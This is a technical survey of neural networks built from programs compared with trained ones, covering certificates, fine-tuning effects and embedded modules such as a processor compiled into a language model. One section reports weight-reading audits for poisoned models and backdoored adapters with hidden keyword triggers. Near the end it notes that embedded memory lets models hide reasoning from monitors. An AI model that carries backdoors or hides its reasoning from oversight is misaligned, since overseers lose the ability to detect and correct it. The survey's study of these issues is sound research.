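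The benchmark InterpBench provides networks that lie between compiled and trained ones. Each is a new transformer trained to carry out the same steps as a program compiled with Tracr, but with more natural-looking weights. The training swaps internal values between runs on different inputs and requires the output to change as it would in the program. This often fails, and when Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 more programs in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, only 8 of the resulting networks passed the paper's check.

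In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used the same technique to make 600 networks from six hand-written programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Every network reached at least 96% accuracy. That is enough for interpretability research, but a proof about the original program doesn't carry over to a network that may be wrong up to 4% of the time. Sun and Toneva also point out that several different algorithms can fit the same network equally well. This matters little for verification, because any program that provably gives the same outputs as the network will do.

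### Audits that read the weights

Language models can also inspect weights directly and report anything suspicious. As part of their replication, Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models as plain text, 190 million per model, and asked which model was poisoned. The poisoned model produces gibberish whenever it sees a certain keyword. Astra could read the files but not run any code.

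Astra picked the right model in all 10 attempts when the poison was mixed in throughout training. When the poison came only from extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 attempts, and guessing would do at least as well 17% of the time. In that case the two models were nearly identical, with small differences spread over all the weights.

Astra never found the keyword. In the first case, some rarely used tokens had trained weights in one model and untouched weights in the other, and Astra mistook those tokens for the trigger. Their weights probably differed because the gibberish drew on the whole vocabulary. In the second case, Astra wrongly concluded that the model had learned to stop early.

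A harder test used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior. Astra had to distinguish adapters that made a model lie or run a scam from adapters that only gave it a harmless personality. It was right in 23 of 32 cases, which is better than chance, but could not describe what the malicious adapters did. When the malicious behavior depended on a hidden keyword, Astra got 13 and 17 of 32 cases right at two levels of reasoning effort, no better than chance. Such an audit can give a reason to distrust a network, but a network that passes may still have a backdoor.

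## What training does to constructed networks

Experiments on small networks give little support to the idea that gradient descent reliably finds the same solution as a compiler or a language model, or that a constructed network keeps its guarantee through further training. Training sometimes succeeds, and its failures have several different causes. If it reliably found the same solution, there would be little reason to construct a network, because one could train it and then certify the result. The owner of a constructed network could also adapt it to new data without starting the proof again if the guarantee survived further training.

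### Learning the same task from examples

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained ten of the 15 architectures in *Spec2Weights* from random weights. For most tasks they tried twelve settings, which combined three learning rates (step sizes), the written width or four times that width, and training with or without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They picked the setting that did best on held-out examples from the training range and trained three networks with it. The written networks get everything right on these tests, while the trained ones vary widely:

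| Task | Training examples | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card-number checksum | 10.2 million numbers | New numbers | 49–51% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Day of the week | Dates from 1900 to 2099 | Other centuries | 7–15% |
| Roman numerals | About half of them, at random | The other half | 96–97% |
| Roman numerals | 1 to 999 | 1,000 to 3,999 | 0% |
| Eight-bit addition | 1% of the inputs | The rest | 42–54% |
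| Maze distances | 10 × 10 mazes | New 10 × 10 mazes | 98.6–99.7% of cells |
| Maze distances | 10 × 10 mazes | 30 × 30 mazes | 0.005–0.15% of cells |
| Chess check | 20,000 positions | New positions | 89% |
| Internet routing | 3,000 packets | New packets | 98% |
| Sudoku validity | New grids at every step | New grids | 100% |

The comparison is uneven because the language model had the specification and gradient descent had only examples. It shows what someone loses by training on examples when a specification exists.

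The Sudoku row shows that failure within a fixed training budget is weak evidence that training can't find a solution. The team had earlier claimed that gradient descent cannot find this rule. The short runs used to choose a setting seemed to support the claim, since none got above about 60% in 8,000 steps. But with 30,000 steps every network reached 100%, even at the written width, and the team withdrew the claim. The 100% is only a statistical estimate, from 12,000 grids per network. The template certificate for the written network relies on its 243 digit detectors, which a trained network need not contain.

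The same caution applies to the comparison in *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026), which compiled exact arithmetic into two language models with 3 and 4 billion weights. The compiled versions solved 99.2% and 100% of six-digit problems correctly. Training small sets of extra weights in the same models instead gave 42% and 62%, but that training used only 12,800 examples and 400 steps.

### Why examples can fail to teach a rule

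Two theorems in *Spec2Weights* explain part of the table. One concerns inputs that are zero in every training example. The day-of-week network has separate inputs for different centuries, and most of them are always 0 in the training dates, which run from 1900 to 2099. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so no number of dates from those two centuries will correct the weights on the always-zero inputs. These weights keep their random starting values, apart from any shrinkage through weight decay.

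The examples fit more than one rule, which is a deeper problem than the choice of inputs. Replacing the separate inputs with a single number for the century, which is active throughout training, made the results worse, with 0.6% to 2.9% correct on the other centuries.

Income tax shows why training examples alone can't guarantee accuracy outside the range they cover. Suppose two tax schedules agree up to $624,000, and above that one charges 35% and the other 37%. Training examples with incomes up to $500,000 are identical under both schedules, so they produce the same network. At $2 million the schedules differ by about $27,500, so the network must be wrong by at least half that, about $13,800, on one of them. This holds for any method of learning from examples. The language model avoided the problem only because it had access to the schedule.

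Adding the missing examples removes the obstacle. For instance, the counting programs that Lee and colleagues trained became exact once their training examples included large counts. But the theorem doesn't explain every failure outside the training range. The letter M appears in Roman numerals below 1,000, as in CM for 900, but the networks trained on those numerals still got every larger one wrong.

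Card numbers differ because the training data leaves out no part of the domain. If the digits are random, one string in ten is valid. Knowing any fifteen of the sixteen digits doesn't improve those odds, since exactly one value of the remaining digit makes the total a multiple of 10. A network that uses only some of the digits therefore does no better than guessing, so training has no partial success to build on. In Sudoku, two equal digits in the same row are enough to prove a grid invalid, which may be why training works there.

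The second theorem turns this into a statement about gradients. It considers a family of checksums that differ only in which positions they double. If two of them treat at least one position alike and differ in k others, the covariance between their answers (1 for valid, 0 for invalid) is exactly

0.05 × 0.2ᵏ

For k = 8 this is about 0.0000001, whereas the variance of each checksum's answers is 0.09, so the two sets of answers are almost unrelated. As a result, the gradient is nearly the same for a large group of such checksums, whichever one produced the labels. The differences shrink exponentially as the strings get longer, so the gradient contains almost no information about which checksum to learn. The written architecture can represent any checksum in the family, so the difficulty lies in learning the right one.

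The theorem covers random digits and a whole family of checksums, while the experiment in the table used one fixed checksum and an even mix of valid and invalid numbers. Training on random digits, as in the theorem, also gave results no better than chance. Starting training with numbers in which only the last two digits vary did not help either.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues have no theorem for the other failures. In the large mazes, small errors probably build up over many steps. They suspect the routing failure comes from too little data, and an earlier, untuned network did reach 100% on that task with ten to a hundred times as many examples.

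### Training on a program's intermediate steps

ALTA produces exact networks for tasks including parity and SCAN, so these tasks can be used to compare constructed networks with trained ones. For parity, Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. The transformers handled some longer strings but failed when a string had more 1s than any in training.

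ALTA's counting program would behave the same way without the rules that the training strings never use. In this case, at least, training led to behavior like that of the program with the fewest layers, rather than the one with the fewest rules, which is the step-by-step program with relative positions.

To give the training much more help, Shaw and colleagues then ran each compiled program on the training strings, recorded every intermediate value, and trained the feed-forward layers to reproduce those values. The other weights came from the compiler. The network trained on records from the relative program was right at every tested length. The network trained on records from the version that numbers the positions failed beyond 20 bits, because training had never involved the later positions. The network trained on records from the counting program failed beyond 20 ones.

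They could predict these results without training anything. They call a program minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change an output on some training example. They proved that if a program is minimal, a slight change to any single compiled feed-forward weight makes the training objective worse, provided that the objective compares intermediate values and penalizes large weights. This does not hold for a program that is not minimal, and some of its weights can change freely without affecting any training example. For example, if no training string has more than 20 ones, the program does not need a rule for 21 ones to fit the training set. Training can erode such a rule even if it starts from the correct weights.

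When Shaw and colleagues cut their SCAN program down to what the training examples require, it still solved every example in the hardest test sets. The training data therefore determined the necessary rules, so missing examples do not explain why all the transformers they trained on input-output pairs generalized poorly. Extra depth did not help, even in the largest transformer, which had 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers.

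Training sometimes produces a program that a person might have written. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks as RASP programs, then searched each program for a small part that was enough to explain the transformer's behavior. They often found a simple program in transformers that had generalized to longer inputs. The results don't show how often training produces such transformers.

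### Architectures designed around fixed weights

For the puzzle games in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann trained the fixed network of 57,289 weights to imitate an exact planner on the levels and visual styles given to the language models. It solved 95% of those levels from their starting positions but only 11% of attempts on the withheld levels, where the weights Astra wrote solved 56%. Changing only the visual style cut its success on familiar levels from 92% to 13%, while Astra's networks lost about one percentage point. The trained network again had less information, since it was trained on 15 to 30 level starts per game while the language models had the source code.

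The networks that Astra designed for itself did far worse under training. Lehmann took one design for each of the 20 games and trained it from random weights for up to six hours. The trained networks succeeded in 1% of attempts on the withheld levels, compared with 89% for the same designs using Astra's weights. They also succeeded in only 1% of attempts on the levels they were training on, so poor generalization does not explain the failure.

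The logic gates that make up these designs are the cause. The output of the "not" gate, 1 − min(ReLU(x), 1), is constant when x is below 0 or above 1, so the gradient there is zero and no correction reaches the weights before the gate. In 9 of the 20 designs, random starting weights left at least 99% of the weights with no gradient. Of the 40 training runs, 9 diverged and 7 ran out of time. More careful starting values might work better, so the 1% is a result for this training setup, not a limit on what training could do.

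### Fine-tuning a compiled transformer

Training that starts from rules goes back at least to Towell and Shavlik's knowledge-based networks of 1994, but the finished network did not have to follow those rules.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used Tracr to study how fine-tuning affects a known mechanism. They compiled a small transformer that counts how often the letter a occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count b instead. In some versions of the training data, the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by the same amount in every string, so the network could get every training example right by continuing to count a's and adding a constant.

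The attention patterns suggest that fine-tuning left the compiled mechanism in place and made a small addition on top of it, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. In the compiled network, every position attends only to a's. This was still true after fine-tuning with a small learning rate. A larger learning rate changed the pattern only when the training data did not contain the shortcut.

The most detailed numbers come from a parallel experiment in which training, not a compiler, produced the original ability to count. Fine-tuning used learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than the original training. At the lower of these rates, removing only 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned network improved its performance on the old task. Retraining on the old task restored the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps in the favorable cases and about 3,000 in the least favorable, whereas a network that had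 never learned to count a's took 4,500. According to the main text, the compiled networks behaved consistently with this.

So a constructed mechanism can survive fine-tuning without preserving a guarantee about the network's output. The compiled network counted a's correctly, but the fine-tuned one gives a different answer and doesn't reliably count b's either. If the shortcut adds 1 to the number of a's, a string with three a's and no b's gets the answer 4 instead of 0. Test strings drawn from the same source as the training data would never reveal the mistake.

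### Reinforcement learning from written weights

Lehmann tested whether reinforcement learning can improve a written network. The tests started from 18 written versions of the fixed network, one for each combination of six games and three language models (Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra). PPO, the trial-and-error algorithm that also trained the Breakout baseline, then ran for 300,000 game steps. Half the runs rewarded only completing a level, and the other half also rewarded getting closer to completion. Two gentler methods ran for the same time: a version of PPO that changes only the nonzero weights and penalizes departures from the original behavior, and plain gradient descent with a very low learning rate.

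| Further training | Success on withheld levels |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Plain gradient descent, very small steps | 22–25% |
| PPO on nonzero weights only | 8–10% |
| Standard PPO | 1% |

In a separate set of runs, most of the drop happened in the first update of standard PPO. Astra's networks fell from 61% to 2% after 8,192 game steps, before PPO could have learned much about the game.

PPO did not seem to be steering the networks toward some wrong strategy. By the first checkpoint, it had changed the weights by about 0.01% of their overall size, and success had fallen to 4%. Random changes of the same size reduced it to 6%. The written weights are simply too fragile for changes on this scale. To measure this, Lehmann added random noise in proportion to the typical size of the weights in each layer (their root mean square):

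| Noise relative to typical weight | Fixed network | Fixed network, zeros left unchanged | Self-designed networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% | 95% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 31% | 45% | 72% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 8% | 44% |

A change of one part in ten million is about as small as float32 rounding. Most of the damage at that level comes from noise in the many weights that should be exactly zero. These zeros block connections that the program does not use, and noise opens each one slightly. The fixed network also repeats one block of layers 128 times per move, and some of its weights are large. If each repetition increased an error by 20%, 128 repetitions would multiply it by more than ten billion. The best move usually leads the second-best by a wide margin, so close decisions do not explain the damage.

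The low learning rate helped only because it left the weights almost unchanged. By the end, plain gradient descent had moved them by about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of their size, and random changes that small did about the same damage. None of the 132 combinations of game, writer, method and reward produced a network that beat both its written starting point and reinforcement learning from random weights.

An obvious remedy is to ask for weights that tolerate small changes. Lehmann told the language models that their networks would have to keep working under noise of 10⁻³. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol achieved this and lost little performance by doing so, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not produce robust networks. Astra's networks solved 60% without noise and 53% with it, though only 10% when the noise was ten times larger. Under PPO, Astra's robust networks still fell from 62% to 7% after one update. Relative to the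 weights, that update was 10 to 100 times larger than it had been for the ordinary networks. In the layer it changed most, the change was typically about 1%, which is roughly the level of noise at which the robust networks also stop working.

Asking language models to repair networks that PPO had trained did not help either. When Lehmann tried this, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually replaced almost every weight, and the resulting networks were about as good as the ones these models write from scratch.

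This is compatible with Jain and colleagues' finding that a compiled mechanism largely survives fine-tuning, because they looked for the mechanism inside the network, while Lehmann measured whether the network still won games. In both studies, larger steps did more damage. The networks also differ in how much error they tolerate. Tracr leaves a wide gap between the attention scores of selected and ignored positions, so small changes to the weights barely affect which positions a head reads. A network that repeats one block 128 times has no comparable margin.

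Lehmann's results cover a narrow set of conditions. Only three or four of the six games had written networks that worked before training, and a preliminary study had already used three of those games. PPO ran with settings meant for training from scratch. Starting from random weights, it never got above 2% on these games, so it may have been unable to improve any network much. PPO also samples moves from the network's output probabilities during training, and the written networks played much worse that way than when they always took the most probable move. Lehmann did not try supervised fine-tuning or games with frequent rewards. Neither study involved a large transformer.

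### What is left of a certificate

A certificate covers one particular set of weights, so the network needs a new proof of correctness after a training step. In principle, a bound on the size of the step could be enough, but the margins are often too narrow. For example, suppose the card-number design, which has a detector for each of the totals 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 140, accepts a string if the outputs of its 15 detectors add up to more than 1/2.

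Sixteen nines add up to 144, so the detectors' outputs should sum to 0. They do, because the contributions of their 45 hidden units cancel. But the values of those units add up to 3,330, so a training step that raised all 45 output weights by 0.0003 would raise the sum to about 1, and the network would accept an invalid number. A real step would rarely push every weight the same way, but it could change individual weights by about that much. The *Spec2Weights* baselines used Adam, a form of gradient descent that can move a weight by about the learning rate in a single step, and their lowest learning rate was 0.0003.

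Some weights do stay where the builder put them. The theorem about inactive inputs holds for any starting values, so training the constructed day-of-week network further on dates from 1900 to 2099 would produce no data-driven changes in its weights on the inputs for other centuries. Weight decay would still shrink them. With a constant learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, a weight of 5 would fall to 3.7 after 30,000 steps. Without decay, these weights would keep their exact values, but training would still change the later layers, which handle dates from every century. The network's answer for a date in 1750 could therefore change even though no training example came from that century, and the training loss would not reveal the change.

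Training does preserve one modest guarantee. If an input is zero throughout training and all the weights on it start at zero, those weights stay zero, with or without weight decay. The input therefore still cannot affect the network's output, however the other weights change.

For any stronger guarantee, the owner has to rerun the check on the new weights. This is easy when the domain is small. Testing the arithmetic circuit on every input takes seconds, whether or not its weights are whole numbers. Likewise, a model checker that uses only a policy's actions can check the policy again after every round of training.

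The other certificates depend on a structure that training destroys:

- The routing certificate is fast because the weights on 12 of the 32 address bits are zero. If training made them nonzero, the check would have to run every address, which would take about 26 hours instead of 23 seconds.
- The card-number certificate merges strings whose running sums are equal. Contributions of 3 and 5 add up to the same total as 5 and 3, but if training has turned the weights into 3.0002 and 5.0001 at some positions and 2.9999 and 4.9998 at others, the sums no longer match. The number of cases could then grow up to tenfold with every digit.
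- The condition for exact float32 arithmetic also fails. A trained weight between 1 and 2 is usually a multiple of nothing larger than 2⁻²³. Measured in steps of that size, a total of 144 is about 1.2 billion, or 72 times the limit.

General-purpose verifiers for trained networks can still check a constructed network after fine-tuning, but their bounds are loose and they take a long time to run. Rounding the weights back to whole numbers would again allow certificates that take little compute, but it would also undo every change smaller than one half, and fine-tuning mostly makes small changes. A guarantee that must survive training therefore needs either constructed weights that stay frozen during training or a constraint that holds for any weights.

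## Constructed modules inside learned networks

Freezing a constructed module's weights keeps its certificate valid while the rest of the network trains. The module is then a fixed function that takes a vector from one part of the network and outputs a vector to another. The error signal still passes backward through it, so the learned parts that feed into it can train.

A proof about the module covers only inputs in the module's encoding. For example, a module may encode "true" as exactly (1, 0), but a learned classifier in front of it is more likely to output something like (0.93, 0.07). The module's behavior on such inputs affects whether the network can learn and what anyone can prove about it afterwards.

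### Programs with parts left to training

Cajal, the small language whose compiler has a correctness proof, accepts programs with free variables, which are names used but not defined in the program. The compiler turns such a program into a function that takes a vector for each free variable, and learned networks supply those vectors.

In their 2025 work on linear neurons, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The network had to return images of a 1 unchanged and turn all other images into images of a 1. The program, `if one(image) then image else toOne(image)`, fixes the conditional and leaves `one` and `toOne` to training.

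An ordinary conditional would block this training. It outputs either A or B, and a slight change in the classifier's output almost never switches the result from one to the other, so the classifier's gradient is zero. Cajal instead outputs the weighted sum α₁A + α₂B, which changes smoothly with the classifier's output (α₁, α₂), so the classifier can learn from errors in the final image.

After training on 60,000 pairs of images, an ordinary network with 627,200 weights produced the same image of a 1 for every input. The network built from the program had no more weights, and it learned to return 1s almost unchanged. The program also made one fault easy to trace. The network failed to return a 1 that looked like a 2, but returned it once the team corrected the classifier's output by hand, which showed that the fault was in the learned part. Adding a training penalty for misclassified digits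 fixed it.

The correctness theorem for programs with free variables requires every variable to receive a vector that the compiler could have produced, here (1, 0) or (0, 1). A learned network might supply (1.3, 4.7), which the theorem does not cover. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues therefore test experimentally whether the combined network works.

For some programs the guarantee can be wider than the theorem. In the second experiment, the network had to decide whether two digits were both even or both odd. Learned classifiers supply x = (x₁, x₂) and y = (y₁, y₂), and a compiled program checks whether they agree. Its output is

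(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, x₁y₂ + x₂y₁)

The network answers "same" if the first number is at least as large as the second. The first minus the second equals (x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂), so the answer is right whenever each classifier gives the larger number to the correct label, even if the classifiers' numbers aren't close to 0 and 1.

With this formula, if both classifiers swap "even" and "odd", the two mistakes cancel and every answer stays the same. Training on only the final answers can therefore produce either labeling, so nobody can assume that x₁ means "even" without checking.

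### Loops and attention heads

The 2026 version of Cajal has loops. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues used a loop for the task of blurring an image of the digit n exactly n times. The program supplies the loop, one learned network supplies n as a vector of ten numbers, and another supplies the blur. If the vector for n has 0.9 in the place for 3 and 0.1 in the place for 4, the output is 0.9 B³x + 0.1 B⁴x, where x is the image and B is one application of the blur.

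The compiled network learned the task, while an ordinary convolutional network blurred all digits by roughly the same amount. But a third network, whose compiled coefficients had been replaced with random numbers, learned it about as well. Compiler correctness therefore cannot explain the benefit on this task. The compiled network did do best on a second task, in which even digits had to stay unchanged, because its program already contained that instruction.

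The loop also made early training less stable. If the learned blur doubles the size of its input, nine repetitions make the input 512 times as large. The compiler's specification allows inputs this large, and the team suggests that a future compiler could limit their size.

*Compiling to transformers* compiles a program into part of an attention head, then trains the transformer with gradient descent. The program, "conditional reverse", reverses a sequence only when a condition holds. In the experiments, a transformer can learn to use a compiled program that specifies only part of its behavior. The purpose is to test interpretability tools on a trained network whose mechanism is partly known. A proof that the compiler is correct doesn't cover the parts of the network learned in training.

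### Known equations with learned corrections

Sheneman's Neural Compiler turns scientific formulas into frozen modules. Gradients pass through a module by the chain rule. If a learned network f produces the input z = f(x) and the module computes M(z), the derivative of the result with respect to one of f's weights is the derivative of M at z times the derivative of f with respect to that weight.

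In the simplest kind of hybrid, the form of the equation is known and stays fixed, and training adjusts only the unknown constants. Sheneman tried this on 15 physics equations with 2% noise in the data. Training recovered the constants to within 1% for 13 of them. It failed on an oscillator and on the Lorentz factor from relativity because gradient descent got stuck, even though the modules computed both formulas correctly.

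In another kind of hybrid, the module computes a known term and a learned network adds a correction. For a damped pendulum, the module computed the gravity term −(g/L) sin θ and the learned network had to supply the damping. Training settled on 5.16 for g/L, but the true value was 9.81. The wrong value can fit the data equally well because the learned network can add the missing −4.65 sin θ. A proof that the module computes its formula exactly therefore doesn't show that the constant in it is right. The hybrid still predicted much better than an ordinary network, with a mean squared error about 18 times smaller on the training range.

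Sheneman proves that a hybrid is exact, even outside the training range, if its learned part converges to the true input for the module. Training is not guaranteed to achieve this, and an exact module can magnify any error that remains. Suppose a chain of modules computes (x² + 1)³. If the true input is 2 but the learned network supplies 2.01, the output is about 128 instead of 125.

Compilation itself did not improve accuracy in these experiments. For single equations, writing the same equation by hand in PyTorch gave numerically identical results. The compiler does provide a uniform way to produce and combine such modules from text.

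### A processor inside a language model

At ICLR 2024, Weng and colleagues presented a system that adds compiled networks to language models for rule-based tasks such as arithmetic. More recent systems add an entire processor.

*Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) describes a 32-bit processor compiled into the language model Qwen3.5-4B. The processor uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that existing C compilers support. It occupies 11 new layers in front of Qwen's original 32 and can run C and MicroPython programs.

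Its main memory uses Gated DeltaNet, a layer type already in Qwen. The layer updates a table at every token. When a key selects one row and the write strength is β, the row's new content is (1 − β) times the old content plus β times the new value. Learned layers usually blend old and new information. The compiler instead sets β to 1, makes each key select exactly one row, and turns off the layer's gradual forgetting. Each write then replaces one row and leaves the others unchanged, as in ordinary computer memory.

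To use the processor, Qwen writes a request in the tool-call format it learned during training. The compiled layers do the calculation and write the response where an external tool's answer would normally appear. Agrawal says this needs no external runtime. But according to PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), a driver program still has to load the processor's firmware into the model's memory and hide the processor's working tokens from Qwen's own layers.

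The evidence for the processor is good, but it consists of tests. OpenNET's *Qwenputer* (2026) reports that the processor passes the official RISC-V test suite. *Qwenputerの中身をほどく* (technews, 2026) adds that its output matched a reference machine's at all of the roughly 230,000 positions compared.

The complete system is less reliable than the processor. On arithmetic tests with 40 questions each, PyTorchKR reports 97.5% to 100% accuracy for the system, compared with 95% to 100% for ordinary Qwen with an external Python tool. One question is worth 2.5 percentage points, so these results show no clear difference. According to technews, Qwen sometimes keeps rechecking an exact result until it runs out of tokens.

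### A trained network compiled into another

QwenPU extends this processor with a vector unit, which lets it run a small neural network as a program. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) calculate that QwenPU needs about 25,000 tokens of internal computation for each character of a story. Their own system, LM², compiles a trained story generator directly into layers and needs one token per character.

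The main obstacle is bfloat16, Qwen's number format, which represents every whole number exactly only up to 256. The story generator therefore uses hidden units that only test whether a whole-number sum z reaches a threshold θ. As in Loom, each test compiles to

ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

or a mirrored form of it. If z can range from ℓ to u, the formula shown involves numbers up to u − θ + 1, and the mirrored form involves numbers up to θ − ℓ. These two limits add up to u − ℓ + 1. As long as u − ℓ is at most 511, one of the limits is therefore at most 256, and that form is exact. Chawla and Dhiman built this restriction into the training. In the second and third hidden layers, for example, every nonzero weight is 1 or −1, and each unit has at most 500 of them.

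The finished generator has 5.7 million nonzero whole-number weights. In the main version, it fills 40 layers in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its output matched that of a separate whole-number implementation in every test, including runs of 300 characters. Chawla and Dhiman note that the tests were not exhaustive.

Even a full proof of this match would provide limited assurance, because the specification is a trained network. That network predicts the next character of text correctly 76% of the time, and it loses track of who is in a story within a few sentences. The compiled layers reproduce these faults exactly.

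A separate program handles the calls by prompting Qwen to judge whether a message requests a story, then comparing the model's scores for "yes" and "no". If "yes" scores higher, Qwen writes the opening sentence and the compiled layers continue the story. The program routed 56 of 60 messages correctly. All 30 story requests reached the generator, but so did four of the other 30 messages, including a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower. A version built on the larger Qwen3.5-4B routed all 60 correctly.

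The compiled layers switch off the contribution of Qwen's own layers during a story and output zero during ordinary text. Qwen's behavior is still not quite the same as before, because the merged model rounds some numbers differently. In tests that always chose the most probable token, the smaller merged model produced the same text as the original in 15 of 16 continuations, and the larger one did so in 11 of 16.

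### The guarantee as a contract

In all these systems, a proof about the module guarantees a correct result if the learned part calls the module when it should, gives it a correctly encoded input from its domain, and uses the output as intended. The proof doesn't establish that these conditions hold. They depend on learned weights, and the evidence for them is usually statistical.

Small error rates add up when a task needs many calls to a module. Suppose a task needs 20 calls and the host model misroutes each one with probability at most 0.02. The probability of at least one misrouted call is then at most 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, even if the failures are correlated. If the failures are independent and each has probability exactly 0.02, the probability is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33. A perfect module doesn't lower either number, because the misrouting happens in the host model.

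The 0.02 is also only an estimate, and supporting it takes many tests. The last column shows roughly how many test calls without a single error would establish each probability with 95% confidence:

| Failure probability per call | Bound for 20 calls | If failures are independent | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.64 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 150 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 600 |
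| 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6,000 |

The larger version of LM² made no routing errors on 60 messages. That supports an upper limit of about 0.05 on the error rate per call, which is too high to usefully bound the chance of a failure over 20 calls. The smaller version made 4 errors in 60, and at that rate there would be a 75% chance of at least one failure in 20 independent calls. These figures apply only to messages like those in the test. A user who looks for messages that confuse the router could cause failures much more often.

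Fine-tuning the host model weakens the contract even if the module stays frozen. The module's proof still holds, but the host may call the module at the wrong times or encode its inputs differently. The owner therefore has to repeat the routing tests, but not the proof.

### Module or external tool

A language model could instead call an ordinary verified program that runs outside the network. The contract is the same, since the model still has to make the call, pass the right input and use the answer. The program's side of the contract is usually easier to establish, because ordinary processors do whole-number arithmetic without rounding, mature tools exist for verifying software, and a program can reject an invalid input with an error message. The program's owner can also correct or replace it without changing the model.

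The strongest argument for putting a module inside the network is that gradients can pass through it. In Cajal's image tasks, the classifiers learned from final answers alone, which would not have worked if the conditional had been an external program that returned only its result. But some internal modules block gradients. The threshold units in LM² have a zero gradient almost everywhere, and Qwen communicates with its processor through discrete tokens, which gradients can't pass through either. These modules give up the main benefit of being inside a network in exchange for exact results. A module can also pass gradients without being made of weights, as Sheneman's hand-written PyTorch equations show.

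A second argument is convenience. Some systems can run only standard network layers, and both Qwenputer and LM² use layer types that Qwen3.5 already has. The owner can distribute the model and the module in a single file, with no separate tool server to maintain. However, Qwenputer and LM² still need extra software, a driver for one and a routing program for the other.

Adding a constructed module can greatly increase a model's size. divagr1925's *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer* lists 9 billion parameters for a model that had about 4 billion before the processor was added. The smaller version of LM² takes up 18.1 GB, whereas its host alone would need about 1.6 GB at two bytes per weight. Much of the increase comes from widening the vector passed between layers from 1,024 to 5,632 numbers, which also enlarges Qwen's own weight matrices. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that a separate small model could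 also run locally, might need fewer resources and would be easier to update. They did not test whether their approach is faster or cheaper.

Keeping everything in one file also exposes the module to changes meant for the host. People often compress language models to fewer bits before running them, which could alter constructed weights that have to be exact. Calculations inside the network can also be harder to monitor, because an embedded processor keeps its data in the model's internal state, whereas an external tool can log every request and answer. In a follow-up to the Qwenputer work, Agrawal describes how models with this kind of memory can learn to hide their reasoning there.

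The published results give no reason to prefer an embedded processor to an external program for exact arithmetic. An embedded module makes more sense when the learned parts have to train through it, or when the system can run only a network. In either case, misrouting remains a risk as long as the host can answer without using the module. A constructed output layer removes that risk because every answer has to pass through it.

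## Constructed output layers that enforce a constraint

A constructed output layer is a fixed layer that corrects the learned network's output if it breaks a stated rule. As long as the layer stays in place, the final output follows the rule whatever the learned weights are, even after further training.

Developers more often penalize violations during training than build the constraint into the output layer. Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, report that such penalties make violations rarer but give no strong guarantee. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, alternate training with formal verification until the verifier finds no violation. The resulting proof applies only to the finished weights.

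### Correcting one linear constraint

Suppose the output y must satisfy a·y ≤ b, where a·y multiplies matching entries of a and y and adds the products. If y breaks the constraint, the shortest way back is in the direction opposite to a. Subtracting ta from y lowers a·y by t|a|². The excess is a·y − b, so t has to be (a·y − b)/|a|². If y already satisfies the constraint, t should be 0. A ReLU covers both cases:

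P(y) = y − a max(0, a·y − b)/|a|²

With a = (1, 1) and b = 1, the two outputs must add up to at most 1. The proposal y = (2, 1) adds up to 3, which is 2 too much. Dividing this excess by |a|² = 2 gives t = 1, so the corrected output is y − ta = (1, 0).

After the correction, a·P(y) = a·y − max(0, a·y − b), which is the smaller of a·y and b, so it never exceeds b. This holds however the learned network computed y. For fixed a and b, the layer is a constructed network with a single ReLU unit.

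Gradients pass through the layer in some directions but not others. The layer maps the proposals (2, 1) and (3, 2) to the same output, (1, 0), so moving from one to the other changes neither the output nor the training loss. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) restores the missing gradient in a similar layer by adding a penalty on the size of the correction.

### Several constraints at once

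Correcting outputs for one constraint at a time can fail. Suppose the outputs must satisfy y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 and y₁ ≥ 0. Correcting the sum by subtracting 1 from each output turns (0, 3) into (−1, 2), which breaks the second constraint. Raising y₁ back to 0 gives (0, 2), which breaks the first again.

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) applies a single correction to the output that brings every violated constraint exactly to its limit and leaves the values of the others unchanged. In the example, it keeps y₁ at 0 and brings the sum to 1, giving (0, 1). The constraints can differ from input to input, but they must be linear in the output, and some output must satisfy them all. They must also be independent, so there can be no more constraints than outputs, though each may have both an upper and a lower limit. Under these conditions, Min and Azizan prove that the corrected network can approximate any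 function that meets the constraints, provided the original network could.

They tested this on optimization problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, using small networks with 200 units per hidden layer. A lower objective is better, but only if the constraints hold:

| Method | Objective | Constraints broken | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −14.28 | None | 1,182 ms |
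| Plain network | −27.43 | All 50 equations, 12 inequalities | 0.32 ms |
| Network trained with penalties | −13.13 | All 50 equations, by small amounts | 0.37 ms |
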